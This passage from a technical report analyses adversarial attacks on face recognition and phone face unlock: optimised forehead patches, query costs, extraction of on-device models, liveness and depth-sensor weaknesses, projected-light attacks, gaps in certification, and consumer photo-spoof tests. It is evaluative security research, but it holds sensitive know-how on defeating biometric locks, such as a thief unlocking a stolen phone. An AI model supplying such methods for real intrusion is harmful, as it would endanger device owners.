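*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, published in September 2025, gives much more detail, but its experiment used only public models. Andrey Kaznacheev and colleagues designed a grey, symmetrical patch that people could wear on the forehead to avoid recognition. They treated ArcFace as a black box and used only its similarity scores. Their program started with a blank patch, tried adding soft blobs at random, and kept whichever most reduced the similarity between photographs of the same person. The researchers say this took about 10,000 queries, although their plot of the optimisation extends to about 20,000.

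In the digital tests, the researchers pasted the patch onto photographs from two public collections, LFW and CelebA. They compared it with an unoptimised rectangle and a piece of another person's forehead. An attack succeeded if the similarity between two pictures of the same person fell below the match threshold.

| Covering on the forehead | ArcFace, LFW | FaceNet, LFW | SphereFace, LFW | ArcFace, CelebA | FaceNet, CelebA |
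|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% | 2.4% | 23.8% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% | 6.0% | 64.3% |
| Optimised patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% | 69.0% | 86.9% |

On ArcFace, almost all of the success came from the optimisation. On FaceNet, which the program never queried, another person's forehead alone worked on 68.2% of the LFW pairs, and the optimised patch added only 18 percentage points. The higher success rate on FaceNet therefore mostly reflects FaceNet's weakness to a changed forehead. The SphereFace result is better evidence that the pattern itself transferred, because the optimised patch succeeded 41 percentage points more often than another person's forehead.

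Restricting the pattern also helped it transfer. Allowing colour lowered the success rate on LFW to 70.1% against ArcFace and 58.2% against FaceNet, where the coloured patch did worse than the borrowed forehead. Without the symmetry requirement, the rates were 65.4% and 68.5%. With a limited number of queries, the program did better in the smaller search space, even though the larger one should in principle contain a pattern at least as strong.

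For the physical test, ten people wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera for 60 seconds, once in indoor light and once in daylight. They moved their heads naturally within a range of 15 degrees. The researchers added ten reference pictures of each participant to LFW and CelebA and searched both collections for the face in every frame. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the light and the collection, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%.

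These physical results have no baseline with a plain patch or with no patch. Judging by the digital tests, any printed rectangle that resembled skin might have produced much of the effect on FaceNet. ArcFace still matched between 28% and 37% of frames to the right person. If the camera recorded 25 frames a second, that would be roughly 430 to 550 frames in each one-minute video. A watchlist system that acts on a single correct match would probably have found most wearers, provided the scores in those frames also reached its threshold.

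Kaznacheev and colleagues call the physical test a proof of concept and list its few participants and controlled conditions among its limits. They did not systematically study how misaligning or partly covering the patch affects the attack, and they expect human observers to notice the patch. They also leave open whether the attack works on commercial systems or on newer network designs such as vision transformers. ArcFace and FaceNet are public, so an attacker can run them at home with no limit on queries. The experiment is therefore evidence that dodging attacks can transfer between public models, but it did not test impersonation.

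### What queries cost

To estimate a gradient from scores alone, an attacker can change one pixel value slightly and see how the score moves:

g_i ≈ [S(x + h · e_i) − S(x)] / h

Here g_i is the estimated effect of value i, h is a small change, and e_i means that only value i changes. A face crop has 37,632 values, so estimating a single gradient would take 37,633 queries. Practical attacks therefore adjust a few parameters, such as the position and size of a blob, or try random changes and keep those that help.

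Kaznacheev and colleagues collected the 2025 rate limits of three commercial services to show why the number of queries matters. The table shows how long queries would take under some of these limits. A million queries is the upper end of the range that Cao and colleagues gave for black-box attacks.

| Limit cited in September 2025 | Time for 10,000 queries | Time for 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|
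| 20 a minute (Azure Face, free tier) | 8.3 hours | 35 days |
| About 3 a second (Face++, entry-level commercial plan) | 56 minutes | 3.9 days |
| 10 a second (Azure Face, paid default) | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 25 a second (Amazon Rekognition, lowest limit for image operations) | 6.7 minutes | 11 hours |

Providers can change these limits, and Amazon's depend on the operation and region. At rates like these, the limit on a paid account delays a 10,000-query attack by minutes. Withholding the scores helps a defender more, because the attacker's search relies on them to measure progress. Withholding embeddings also helps, because *Do Not Return Similarity* explains that an attacker who can collect them may train a substitute network to reproduce them, then attack the substitute with full access to its weights. Either method helps the attacker only if the target uses the same service, and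 a phone's built-in face unlock doesn't normally have a public interface that returns scores.

If the system returns only yes or no, the attacker can start with an input that already gets the desired answer, then search between it and the picture they want to use for the point where the answer changes. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate that point to within about a thousandth of the original distance. The attacker then needs many more queries to find out how to move along the boundary between the two answers without crossing it.

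This method suits dodging better than impersonation, because a dodger can start with a picture of almost anyone else, while an impersonator needs an image that the system already accepts as the target person, such as a good photograph. A thief who had such an image would use it to unlock the phone without altering it, since nobody checks whether it looks like the thief. A fraudster might still have a use for the method if a human reviewer also compares the picture with an altered identity document.

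On an iPhone, an attacker making 10,000 queries would have to enter the passcode after every five, or 2,000 times in all. Attackers practising on their own phone could do this, but at ten seconds per query they would need 28 hours, and they would have to print or display a new pattern each time. The phone would refuse most of the patterns without showing which came closest. On a door terminal with no attempt limit, the attacker would need to spend the same 28 hours in front of the door.

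### Models shipped inside apps

Many apps run their models on the phone, so everyone who downloads the app gets a copy of the model. *THEMIS* (2025), a study of how to mark such models with proof of ownership, examined 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 with models in TensorFlow Lite, a common format for phones. Of their 1,366 models, 1,345 (98.5%) were readable and 21 were encrypted. The true share of protected models is probably higher, because the researchers selected apps by keywords and file names, which a developer who hides a model may also disguise.

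*NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an older study in which 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models, and extraction worked on 66% of the rest. Models were therefore unprotected or extractable in about 80% of the apps. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, cites work that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. It also describes an automated tool that could reuse the models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. These figures cover many kinds of model, so the share for face recognition could be different.

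An attacker who can only inspect a model can still use it to choose a surrogate. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, looked for public pre-trained models closely resembling those in ten Android apps and computed adversarial examples on the public versions. The attack succeeded on all ten apps. A follow-up, *Smart App Attack* (2022), focused on apps whose developers had adapted a public model to their own task. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a review of security for AI on phones, that the follow-up's attack succeeded on 38 of 53 such apps (72%).

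Models on phones usually come in a form that can only make predictions, which prevents an attacker from computing gradients directly. Newer tools can convert some back into a form that allows gradients to be computed. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports that one tool, REDLC, recovered 18 common networks from compiled programs with 99% accuracy. Attacks on the recovered networks then reduced the targets' accuracy by 88.65% on average. Like most results with image files, these figures don't account for the effects of a camera.

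*SoK* cautions that access to a model doesn't by itself make the whole system exploitable. It calls control over the input a strong assumption, because the phone's owner normally decides what the camera sees. This reasoning holds for an app that checks the owner's skin for cancer, but not for a stolen phone or fraudulent account opening, where the attacker holds the camera.

A recovered model may also be the wrong one. If a bank's app sends the selfie to a server for matching, the app may contain only a face detector or part of the liveness check. The attacker can study those stages in detail but still has to use transfer or queries to attack the matching model.

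### What encryption and secure hardware change

Encryption protects a stored model, but the phone has to decrypt the model to use it. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of an on-device AI component for Android, explains that someone with full control of a running device can capture a model as the software loads it. An attacker can do this on their own phone, since each copy of an app usually contains the same network. *THEMIS* recovered 19 of the 21 encrypted models in its study, while an earlier tool recovered 7. Developers can also scramble a model's structure without encrypting it. *SoK* reports that one such method, DynaMO, cut the share of weights an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%, but increased memory use by 28.1%.

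Secure hardware offers stronger protection. A trusted execution environment is a part of the device whose memory is separate from the ordinary operating system, so an attacker needs more than control of that system to read a model running inside the environment. Space there is limited and coordinating it with the phone's fast AI chips is difficult, so some designs protect only the most important parts of a network. One of them, NNSplitter, keeps 0.002% of the weights in secure hardware, and accuracy drops to 10% for anyone who runs the rest without them. Researchers have also inferred a network's architecture from a phone's power use, which doesn't reveal the weights but could help an attacker pick a surrogate.

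Apple does not protect all its models this way. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files from several of Apple's operating systems and found readable parameters in 368. The main protection they observed was the sealed system volume, which keeps changes to system files from lasting past a restart but doesn't stop anyone from reading the files. On a virtual iPhone with its restrictions removed, changing 16 bytes of one model reversed seven of eight test predictions. A restart restored the original behaviour.

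None of the paper's eight main findings concerns Face ID. The paper tested models for tasks such as filtering text messages and predicting battery charging, and Apple may see little reason to keep those models secret. Apple says Face ID computes its representation of a face in a protected part of the processor, so an attacker can't assume that Face ID's network is as easy to copy as a text filter.

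If the network stays hidden, a thief has to rely on attacks that transfer from public models such as ArcFace and FaceNet. These models are a poor fit because they work on ordinary photographs, while Face ID uses an infrared picture and a map of the face's shape. The thief also lacks the owner's stored face. If a system used ordinary photographs and an attacker had recovered its network, the attacker could approximate the owner's embedding by running a picture from social media through it, even if the phone kept the stored version safe. This is harder with Face ID because a picture from social media contains no infrared data and no direct measurement of depth.

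## Liveness checks, depth sensors and certification

Even if a pattern computed on ArcFace transferred to a phone's own matching network, the phone might stay locked, because the same capture must also pass the liveness check. A change that produces a match can also make the picture look less like a living face.

### Winning the match and passing the liveness check

A photograph of the owner matches well because it shows the right face, but it is a sheet of paper. Glasses with a computed pattern are worn by a living person with real skin, depth and moving eyes, so few of the usual signs of a fake are present. However, the wearer has the wrong face, and the pattern has to make up the whole difference in similarity.

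A larger or more vivid pattern makes the attacker's face match the target's more closely but looks less natural. Suppose a phone requires a score of at least 0.5 for both similarity and liveness. A faint pattern scores 0.30 for similarity and 0.90 for liveness, a medium one 0.45 and 0.60, and a strong one 0.70 and 0.20. The faint and medium patterns pass the liveness check and the strong one passes the face match, but none passes both, so the phone stays locked.

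An attacker who has both networks can look for a compromise by minimising a combined loss:

E_t [ L_id(t(x′)) + μ · L_live(t(x′)) ]

L_live is high when the liveness check detects a fake, and μ sets its weight. Attackers use the same method against patch detectors. It requires both models or good surrogates for them. A phone that stays locked doesn't normally show which test failed, so a thief can't tell whether to make the pattern stronger or weaker.

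A liveness check for colour pictures looks for the traces that printing, displaying and rephotographing leave. Those traces appear only after the attacker has finished the image file, so a pattern computed for a print or screen also has to counteract defects that aren't in the file yet. Patnaik, Chansoriya and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this problem in *AdvGen*.

The researchers trained one network to turn a picture of a live face into an imitation of a printed or displayed copy. A second network learned to add changes to the original picture that would survive this process and make the copy pass as live. To keep the person recognisable, the second network's loss included a term equal to 1 minus the ArcFace similarity between the original and altered pictures. In tests with four face datasets and ten liveness checks, the attack success rate rose to 82.01%.

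These pictures already showed the right people, so the identity term only had to preserve a match. It is much harder to compute glasses that make a thief's face match the owner's and also pass as natural. The four collections consist of ordinary colour recordings, so the result doesn't apply to infrared or depth sensors.

### What each sensor records

The cheapest liveness check uses the phone's existing colour camera and a neural network trained on labelled pictures of real faces and fakes. Many such networks also learn to estimate depth, which makes them less dependent on the look of one kind of paper. However, they estimate depth from cues such as shading and perspective, which a good photograph reproduces.

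A near-infrared camera uses a lamp whose light is just outside the visible range. Materials that look the same to the eye can reflect this light quite differently, and phone screens emit almost none of it. An attacker therefore has to design a pattern for infrared, as some researchers have done.

A structured-light sensor projects a known pattern of dots or stripes and photographs it from slightly to one side. The nearer a surface is, the further the pattern shifts in the picture:

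shift in pixels = f × b / Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels, b is the distance between projector and camera, and Z is the distance to the surface. Suppose f is 600 and b is 2.5 cm. On a cheek 35 cm away, the dots shift by 42.9 pixels, and on the tip of the nose, 3 cm nearer, they shift by 46.9. On a photograph of the same face held at 35 cm, the dots on the nose and the cheek both shift by 42.9 pixels. Tilting the photograph makes the shift change steadily from one edge to the other, which still indicates a flat surface.

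A time-of-flight sensor measures how long the infrared light it emits takes to return. Light from a surface 3 cm nearer returns about 0.2 billionths of a second earlier. The resulting depth map is similar to one from a structured-light sensor, but the two kinds of sensor make different errors.

A challenge-and-response check requires something an attacker could not have recorded in advance, such as a turn of the head. The software may also flash colours on the screen and look for their reflection on the skin. These checks take time, so they suit opening a bank account better than unlocking a phone dozens of times a day.

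The table shows what each kind of check would typically register for each of four kinds of fake. Good fakes and poor sensors can make these differences harder to detect.

| | Flat print | Screen | Mask | Patterned accessory on a live person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colour camera** | Paper texture, altered colours, visible edges | Glare, interference from the pixel grid | Stiff or shiny skin, gaps at the eyes | Real, moving skin around an unusual object |
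| **Near-infrared** | A face whose brightness depends on the ink | A mostly dark rectangle | A shaded face, perhaps with the wrong reflectance for skin | Real skin; printed colours may fade |
| **Structured light** | A flat surface | A flat surface | A face-shaped surface | The wearer's own face plus the accessory |
| **Time of flight** | A flat surface | A flat surface, perhaps with errors from the glass | A face-shaped surface | The wearer's own face plus the accessory |
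| **Challenge and response** | No response | A recording that can't follow a new request | Head turns, but often a stiff mouth and eyes | A normal response |

Depth sensing is very effective against prints and screens but much less effective against masks. None of the five methods gives a strong reason to reject someone wearing patterned glasses, because the wearer is alive. Depth still hinders this attacker, mainly when the phone compares faces, because the depth map records the shape of the attacker's own nose and cheekbones, which a printed pattern doesn't change.

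The attacker can respond by optimising the shape as well as the colours. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023), Yang, Liu and colleagues computed coloured 3D surfaces and tested them on commercial products, including four anti-spoofing services, two phones and two access control systems.

### Face ID and the Pixel's face unlock

Face ID combines an infrared camera with structured light. Apple's early *FaceID Security Guide* says it projects over 30,000 dots. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* says depth information "isn't found in print or 2D digital photographs".

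The phone captures infrared images and depth maps in random order and projects a random dot pattern specific to the device. Apple describes both as measures against digital and physical spoofs. A recording of one session would probably not match the capture order of the next, and light computed to disturb one phone's dots would not fit another phone's pattern. Practising on a second phone is therefore less useful to a thief, and a ready-made attack for all iPhones is harder to build. The phone also digitally signs the captures, which mainly protects against injected images.

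These measures do little against computed glasses on a live wearer, so the face-matching step has to stop them. Apple says it developed its matching networks with more than a billion images, including infrared and depth images. To pass as the owner, an attacker would presumably need glasses that affect both the infrared picture and the measured shape of the face. Face ID would not reject someone just for wearing glasses, since Apple designed it to work with eyeglasses, hats, scarves and many types of sunglasses.

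Some of Face ID's protection depends on the owner's settings. The attention check, which looks for open, attentive eyes, turns off when the owner turns on VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. The owner can also disable it separately. Without it, an attacker could cover the eyes with an opaque pattern. On newer iPhones, the owner can also allow Face ID to work with a face mask, which leaves less of the face to compare, but the phone then always requires the attention check. Apple's documentation describes these features but doesn't give a success rate for fakes.

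Google's Pixel 4, released in 2019, used infrared depth hardware for face unlock. The Pixel 8, released in 2023, relied instead on the ordinary front camera and machine learning. Google announced that this system met Android's highest security class, so owners could also use their face in payment and banking apps.

The Android 17 compatibility document, which sets requirements for phone makers, explicitly allows for face unlock with a single colour camera. On such phones, an attacker's printed colours can affect both the match and the liveness check, as in most published research. On an iPhone, the colours matter only as far as they change the infrared image.

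### Projected light against a depth scanner

A depth sensor that relies on projected light may be vulnerable to an attacker who adds more light. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) used an off-the-shelf camera and projector to attack ordinary face recognition, without requiring the attacker to wear anything special. *ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) added a model of how skin reflects projected light and a simulation of the camera's image processing. Both attacks change how the face looks in a flat picture.

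Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, used light to change the measured shape instead. Their target was a structured-light scanner that projects stripes. One common type takes N pictures and moves the stripes slightly between them. The brightness at a point on the face rises and falls as the stripes move, and the scanner calculates the stripe position, or phase φ, from these brightness values:

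tan φ = Σ I_n sin(2πn/N) / Σ I_n cos(2πn/N)

I_n is the brightness in picture n, with the pictures numbered from 0. With four pictures, this reduces to (I₁ − I₃) / (I₀ − I₂). If I₀ to I₃ are 150, 100, 50 and 100, the phase is 0. An error in the phase becomes an error in depth, so an attacker who changes the phase at a point on the face moves that point forwards or backwards in the scan.

A steady extra lamp doesn't achieve this, because adding 40 to all four values leaves both differences, and so the phase, unchanged. If extra light adds 40 only to the second picture, the phase becomes about 22 degrees. The attacker therefore has to change the light in step with the scanner or take control of its projector.

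Li and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of two scanner types. Against a scanner that takes several pictures, they altered the stripes from its own projector, which they acknowledge a real attacker usually can't do. Against a scanner that uses a neural network to estimate depth from a single striped picture, they added light from another projector. The calculation above can't cancel this light because there is only one picture.

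The attack optimises the added light by modelling each step from its reflection on the skin to the reconstructed shape and the recognition result. It applies expectation over transformation to a solid face by averaging over simulated head movements in three dimensions. Other terms in the objective limit how much the shape changes and penalise changes in the middle of the face, where people notice them most. A thief alone with a phone wouldn't need those limits, and the attack might work better without them.

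Li and colleagues tested five recognition models, four that work on sets of 3D points and one that works on depth images. They trained the models on three public collections of 3D faces, plus scans of ten people made with their own equipment. The paper's introduction gives average success rates of 95% for dodging and 47% for impersonation, but doesn't separate results for simulated light from those for light projected onto real faces.

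As in the tests of printed glasses, the models only matched each face to one of a set of known people, so impersonating someone was easier than it would be when unlocking a phone. The attacker had white-box access to the recognition model and, in the version with added light, to the network that reconstructed the face.

For the physical tests, the researchers built their own scanner from an industrial camera and a home projector. The attack with added light needed a second projector aimed at the face. It also needed a correction for the way projectors distort brightness, or the success rate would drop. The face was about 1.5 metres from the equipment, roughly four times as far as people hold a phone. An intruder would have trouble setting this up at a door, but a thief with a stolen phone could work in private.

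Li and colleagues cite Face ID as an example of structured light, but their experiments don't show that it is vulnerable. The scanner they tested projected visible stripes, while Face ID projects infrared dots in a pattern that differs between phones. Face ID also compares an infrared picture and runs a liveness check, and the scanner did neither. The study does undermine the broader assumption that a face recognition system is safe from computed attacks because it measures depth.

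*Face De-Identification* presents the same method as a way to protect privacy, which fits the higher success rate for dodging. But a person avoiding recognition would have to keep a projector pointed at their own face, and most street cameras don't measure depth.

### What the standards count

Biometric laboratories use the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 to test and report how well a product resists presentation attacks. It defines two error rates for the liveness check. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes of one kind that the check accepts as real. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real faces that it rejects as fake. Neither rate means much without the other, because a check that rejected every face would have an APCER of 0% and a BPCER of 100%.

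A third rate, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the share of fakes that the complete system, including both the liveness check and the match, accepts as the target person. Older documents call it the impostor attack presentation match rate (IAPMR), and Android calls it the spoof acceptance rate.

For a good photograph of the owner, the combined rate is only slightly below the APCER, because nearly every photograph that passes as live also matches. For a computed pattern, it can be far lower. If 80% of attempts with patterned glasses pass as live and 10% of those match the owner, the APCER is 80% but the combined rate is 8%. A product's APCER for photographs is therefore a poor predictor of how well it would resist the glasses.

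ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test liveness checks and report the results, but it sets no pass mark and no fixed list of fakes. A claim that a product complies with the standard means little unless the maker also says which fakes the laboratory used, how many attempts it made and what it found.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for logging in without passwords, certifies biometric components after tests by accredited laboratories. It grades fakes by the time, skill and equipment an attacker needs. A printed photograph is Level A, a paper mask or a video of the person is Level B, and a custom silicone mask is Level C. FIDO applies its limit on successful attacks to each kind of fake separately, so good results with prints can't offset a weakness to masks.

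In its evaluation of presentation attack detection, first published in 2023, NIST runs software from many developers on the same stored images of real faces and fakes. This makes the results easy to compare, but the evaluation covers only software that works on ordinary camera images, so it can't measure what an infrared lamp or a dot projector adds. Because the images are stored, it also can't test attacks adapted to a particular algorithm.

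### Android's three classes

Google sets its own limits for Android phones. In 2018, it set a single threshold of 7% for the spoof and impostor rate, as Biometric Update's *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication* reported (the title wrongly calls this the false acceptance rate, or FAR). Biometrics with a rate above 7% could still unlock a phone, but could not approve payments that depended on a protected key. According to SecureIDNews' *Biometrics in Android P operating system graded on new measures of security*, phones using these weaker biometrics also required the PIN or a strong biometric after four hours without use.

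Android now sorts biometric sensors into three classes. The Android 17 document confirms maximum spoof acceptance rates of 7% for Class 3 and 20% for Class 2, and sets 30% for Class 1. It also sets separate limits for each level of fake. Android's *Biometrics* lists what each class may unlock.

| | Class 3 (strong) | Class 2 (weak) | Class 1 (convenience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spoof acceptance rate, overall** | 7% | 20% | 30% |
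| **Level A fakes** | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| **Level B fakes** | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| **Any single kind of fake** | 40% (7% recommended) | 40% (20% recommended) | 40% (30% recommended) |
| **Lock screen** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Apps that ask for a face or fingerprint** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Protected keys, for example for payments** | Yes | No | No |
| **Longest time before the PIN, pattern or password** | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

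All three classes have the same limit for false acceptances, 1 in 50,000, so a higher class doesn't guarantee better rejection of random strangers. Classes 2 and 3 must also protect the path from camera to decision, so that someone who has taken over the operating system can't insert a false face. Android strongly recommends a liveness check but doesn't require one. A phone that rejected enough fakes by other means, such as matching depth, could meet the limit for fakes without it.

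Class 3 is weaker against some fakes than "7%" suggests, because Android's required limits apply to averages over several kinds of fake. Suppose a laboratory tries four Level A and two Level B fakes equally often. One Level B fake works 40% of the time and the other five fakes never work. The average is 20% for Level B and 6.7% overall, so the phone meets every required limit, though it exceeds the recommended 7% for each kind of fake. A thief who knew which fake worked would unlock the phone within five attempts 92% of the time, if the attempts were independent.

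The limits on attempts also differ between classes. In Classes 1 and 2, the phone must ask for the PIN, pattern, password or a Class 3 biometric after three failures. Class 3 is subject only to the general limit of twenty failures. Android also strongly recommends a pause of at least 30 seconds after five failures. If attempts are independent, a fake that works at exactly the permitted overall rate would succeed within three attempts on a Class 2 phone 49% of the time, and within twenty on a Class 3 phone 77% of the time. The stronger class is therefore not always harder to break into if the maker uses everything the rules permit.

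Industry critics considered 7% too lax for Android's "strong" class. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* cites the view that the APCER should be closer to 1%. The APCER covers only the liveness check, while Android's rate also covers the match, but the difference is small for a good photograph. An attacker with five independent tries would succeed about 5% of the time at a 1% rate, compared with 30% at 7%.

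At the other end, Class 1 may be open to ordinary photographs, and Android's developer guidance includes a warning that a maker could show the owner: "A photo of you may unlock your device". (The next section covers what consumer tests have found.)

### What a pass proves

Phones need independent third-party testing of their spoof acceptance rate, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats*. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* sets out the procedure. Testers enrol at least ten people and make at least ten unlock attempts per person with each kind of fake. The rate is

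SAR = Σ S_i / (U × E) × 100%

S_i is the number of successful unlocks for person i, U is the number of attempts per person and E is the number of people. The minimum is 100 attempts for each kind of fake. If 7 of those attempts succeed, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 14%, even if the attempts were independent.

Google recommends a larger test, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. This takes 385 attempts per person and, at 30 seconds each with ten people, about 32 hours. A measured rate of 7% could mean a true rate anywhere from 2% to 12%, so even a phone that passes the larger test may exceed the limit.

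More attempts on the same ten faces don't make the sample of faces larger. Suppose a tester tries a fake of each person ten times, and the phone accepts one person's fake in 7 of those tries but never accepts the other nine. Its spoof acceptance rate is 7%. Most owners would be safer than that figure suggests, but about one in ten might be very badly protected. Android asks testers to try different genders, age groups and ethnicities when they set up the test, because performance can differ substantially between them, but ten people can't represent all the combinations.

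Attempts in which the phone doesn't get enough data to compare faces don't count towards the rate or towards the limit on failed attempts. An accessory that keeps the phone from capturing a usable face therefore wastes a thief's time but doesn't use up any attempts.

A more basic limit on what the result proves is the choice of fakes. Android's current list for faces has printed photographs, photographs and videos on a screen, and 3D-printed masks. Each fake must match the owner's face when the liveness check is off, or the tests made with it are invalid. This rule is sensible because it prevents a phone from getting credit for rejecting a bad likeness. Computed glasses that reliably matched the owner would also meet this requirement, but they are not on the list.

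However, according to its text, the protocol mainly measures resistance to facsimiles, meaning likenesses of the owner. It leaves out attacks with LEDs and patterns that work as a kind of master print, and presumably also computed accessories. A photograph of the owner with small computed changes, as in *AdvGen*, is still a likeness, so testers could include it, but they don't have to.

None of the other schemes appears to require patterns optimised against the product either. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the tester chooses the fakes, so a laboratory could use such patterns and report the result. FIDO's examples are likenesses of the target. NIST tests every algorithm on the same images, rather than on images tailored to each one. A certificate may therefore be good evidence that a phone resists photographs and masks without showing whether it resists accessories with optimised patterns.

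Testers have good reasons to prefer fixed fakes that another laboratory can reproduce. Phones tested with the same kinds of photographs and masks can be compared, and repeating the test after a software update shows whether a phone has improved. A result with an optimised pattern also depends on the tester's surrogate models, computing time and skill, so if one laboratory succeeds and another fails, the cause may be a difference between the laboratories rather than the phones.

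An update that changes the network slightly may also stop an optimised pattern from working, even though a new pattern would work just as well. The phone could then pass a repeat test without being any safer. If most thieves use photographs, as the evidence on real attackers suggests, a test with photographs measures the more common danger.

But the protocol already adapts to each product to some extent. Testers first vary the position of the fake and conditions such as lighting to find the setup in which it works best, then measure how often it succeeds there. This is a small search against the target, like the search for three colour values that got prints past a liveness check. A certification scheme could extend it by giving every laboratory the same public surrogate models and the same number of attempts to develop a pattern. The results would be comparable between phones, but they would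 show only what an attacker with those resources can do.

Google acknowledges this gap in its test. It says in the protocol that attacks other than likenesses have not yet been shown to work against depth-based face authentication, but that future research may well show that they do, and that it will then revise the test. This statement was already in the July 2024 version, a year after Li and colleagues published their attack on a depth scanner. Google may be waiting for an attack on a complete product, but few researchers test complete products, and phone makers have little reason to pay for such a test if certification doesn't require it.

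## What tests on real phones have found

Consumer organisations have tested complete phones in far greater numbers than academic researchers have. They mostly use a printed photograph of the owner, the simplest fake on Android's list.

### Printed photographs

Speight reported in April 2026, in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, that the British consumer organisation Which? had tested 208 phones since October 2022. A printed photograph fooled 133 of them, or 64%. The share of phones fooled was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025.

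The testers made crude fakes by printing photos that were not particularly high-resolution on normal paper with an office printer, according to Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*, which covers the first 48 phones. The 19 of those that failed cost between about £90 and £950.

The Dutch consumers' association, the Consumentenbond, has found similar results. Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo* describes the association's 2019 test, in which some of the pictures came from social media and CCTV. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) gives the association's latest count, which covers only phones still on sale.

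| Organisation | Period | Phones tested | Opened by a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond | 2019 | 110 | 42 (38%) |
| Which? | August 2022 to 2023 | 48 | 19 (40%) |
| Which? | October 2022 to early 2026 | 208 | 133 (64%) |
| Consumentenbond | June 2023 to July 2026 | 133 | 92 (69%) |

These figures don't show that individual makers' phones became worse, because the organisations choose which phones to test. A year with more cheap models would have a higher failure rate even if no maker had changed anything. The two recent counts also overlap, since both organisations tested the OnePlus 15 and phones from Samsung's Galaxy S25 range. But both found that a photograph unlocked well over half of the phones they tested.

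All the iPhones passed, as did Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 and Samsung's Galaxy S26 series. Speight adds that the 3D systems on some "Pro" Android models, such as Honor's, are also much harder to trick. A high price doesn't guarantee a pass, since an Oppo phone costing €1,300 and a Galaxy S25 Ultra costing €1,250 both failed the Dutch tests.

Which? gives each phone a pass or a fail, not a spoof acceptance rate, so readers can't tell how many tries a thief would need. Two Nokia phones failed in the Which? laboratory, but Nokia told Which? that its own tests with printed pictures had found no problem. The results could differ because of the pictures, the light, the number of tries or the faces.

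Whether a fake face unlocks a phone seems to depend partly on whose face it copies. In *Facial Recognition Research*, Gonzalez and Moles (2022) tested five Android phones for the security firm IOActive, all of which relied on an ordinary colour camera. The researchers enrolled five people and normally made 20 attempts per person on each phone, using flat pictures and 3D masks. They unlocked every phone for at least one person, but the results with flat pictures varied between people. The researchers suspected that skin tone and the camera's handling of contrast played a part, though five people were too few to establish this. A phone that rejects a photograph of one tester may therefore still accept a photograph of its owner.

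A thief who can unlock a phone with a photograph of its owner does not need optimisation, a surrogate model or a coding agent. A computed pattern gives a thief a new way in only if the phone rejects photographs, and at most 75 of the 208 phones that Which? tested did so. Researchers who report that a pattern unlocked a phone therefore also need to show that an ordinary photograph did not.

### The RealAI glasses

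The best-known demonstration of patterned glasses on phones lacks that comparison. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, described a test by RealAI, a Chinese company that grew out of Tsinghua University. RealAI used a photograph of the target to compute a pattern for the area around the eyes, and a tester wore the pattern on a pair of glasses. The glasses reportedly opened 19 Android phones within 15 minutes but failed on an iPhone 11. The Android phones came from the five leading Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to a flagship released in December 2020.

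RealAI does not appear to have published a technical account of the test. Press reports omit the names of the Android models, the number of attempts on each phone, the similarity scores and the number of people who wore the glasses. BestHub's *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, a weak source, states that the team enrolled the same face on all 20 phones. If so, all 19 successes were against one person's face. They suggest that the attack worked on many phones, but they don't show how often new glasses would work for a different attacker and owner. In Sharif and colleagues' experiment with printed glasses, the result depended heavily on who the attacker and target were.

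The reports also differ on speed. BestHub says the phones opened instantly, but Kang's figure of 15 minutes would leave time for many failed tries. On a stolen phone, those tries could trigger the passcode requirement.

The demonstration would have been much more informative if the team had also tested each phone with an ordinary photograph of the owner and with glasses carrying an unaltered print of the owner's eyes. In the Dutch test of 2019, photographs opened 38% of phones. At that rate, about seven of RealAI's 19 would have opened without any computed pattern, although the Chinese phones may have been better or worse at rejecting photographs. An unaltered print might have opened others, since a piece of another person's forehead was enough to fool FaceNet in many of Kaznacheev and colleagues' digital tests.

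The report is therefore reasonable evidence that someone wearing patterned glasses could unlock some Android phones in early 2021. It gives no usable success rate, and all the phones it tested are now more than five years old.

### 3D-printed patches

*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, a peer-reviewed paper from 2023, comes closer to measuring what computed objects can do. Yang and colleagues tested 3D-printed patches that an attacker wears over the eyes and nose. Two of them listed RealAI as an affiliation and two others had been interns there, but the paper does not describe the 2021 glasses.

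The researchers used a 3D morphable model, which describes any face as an average face plus weighted variations:

S = S̄ + B_id α + B_exp β

T = T̄ + B_tex τ

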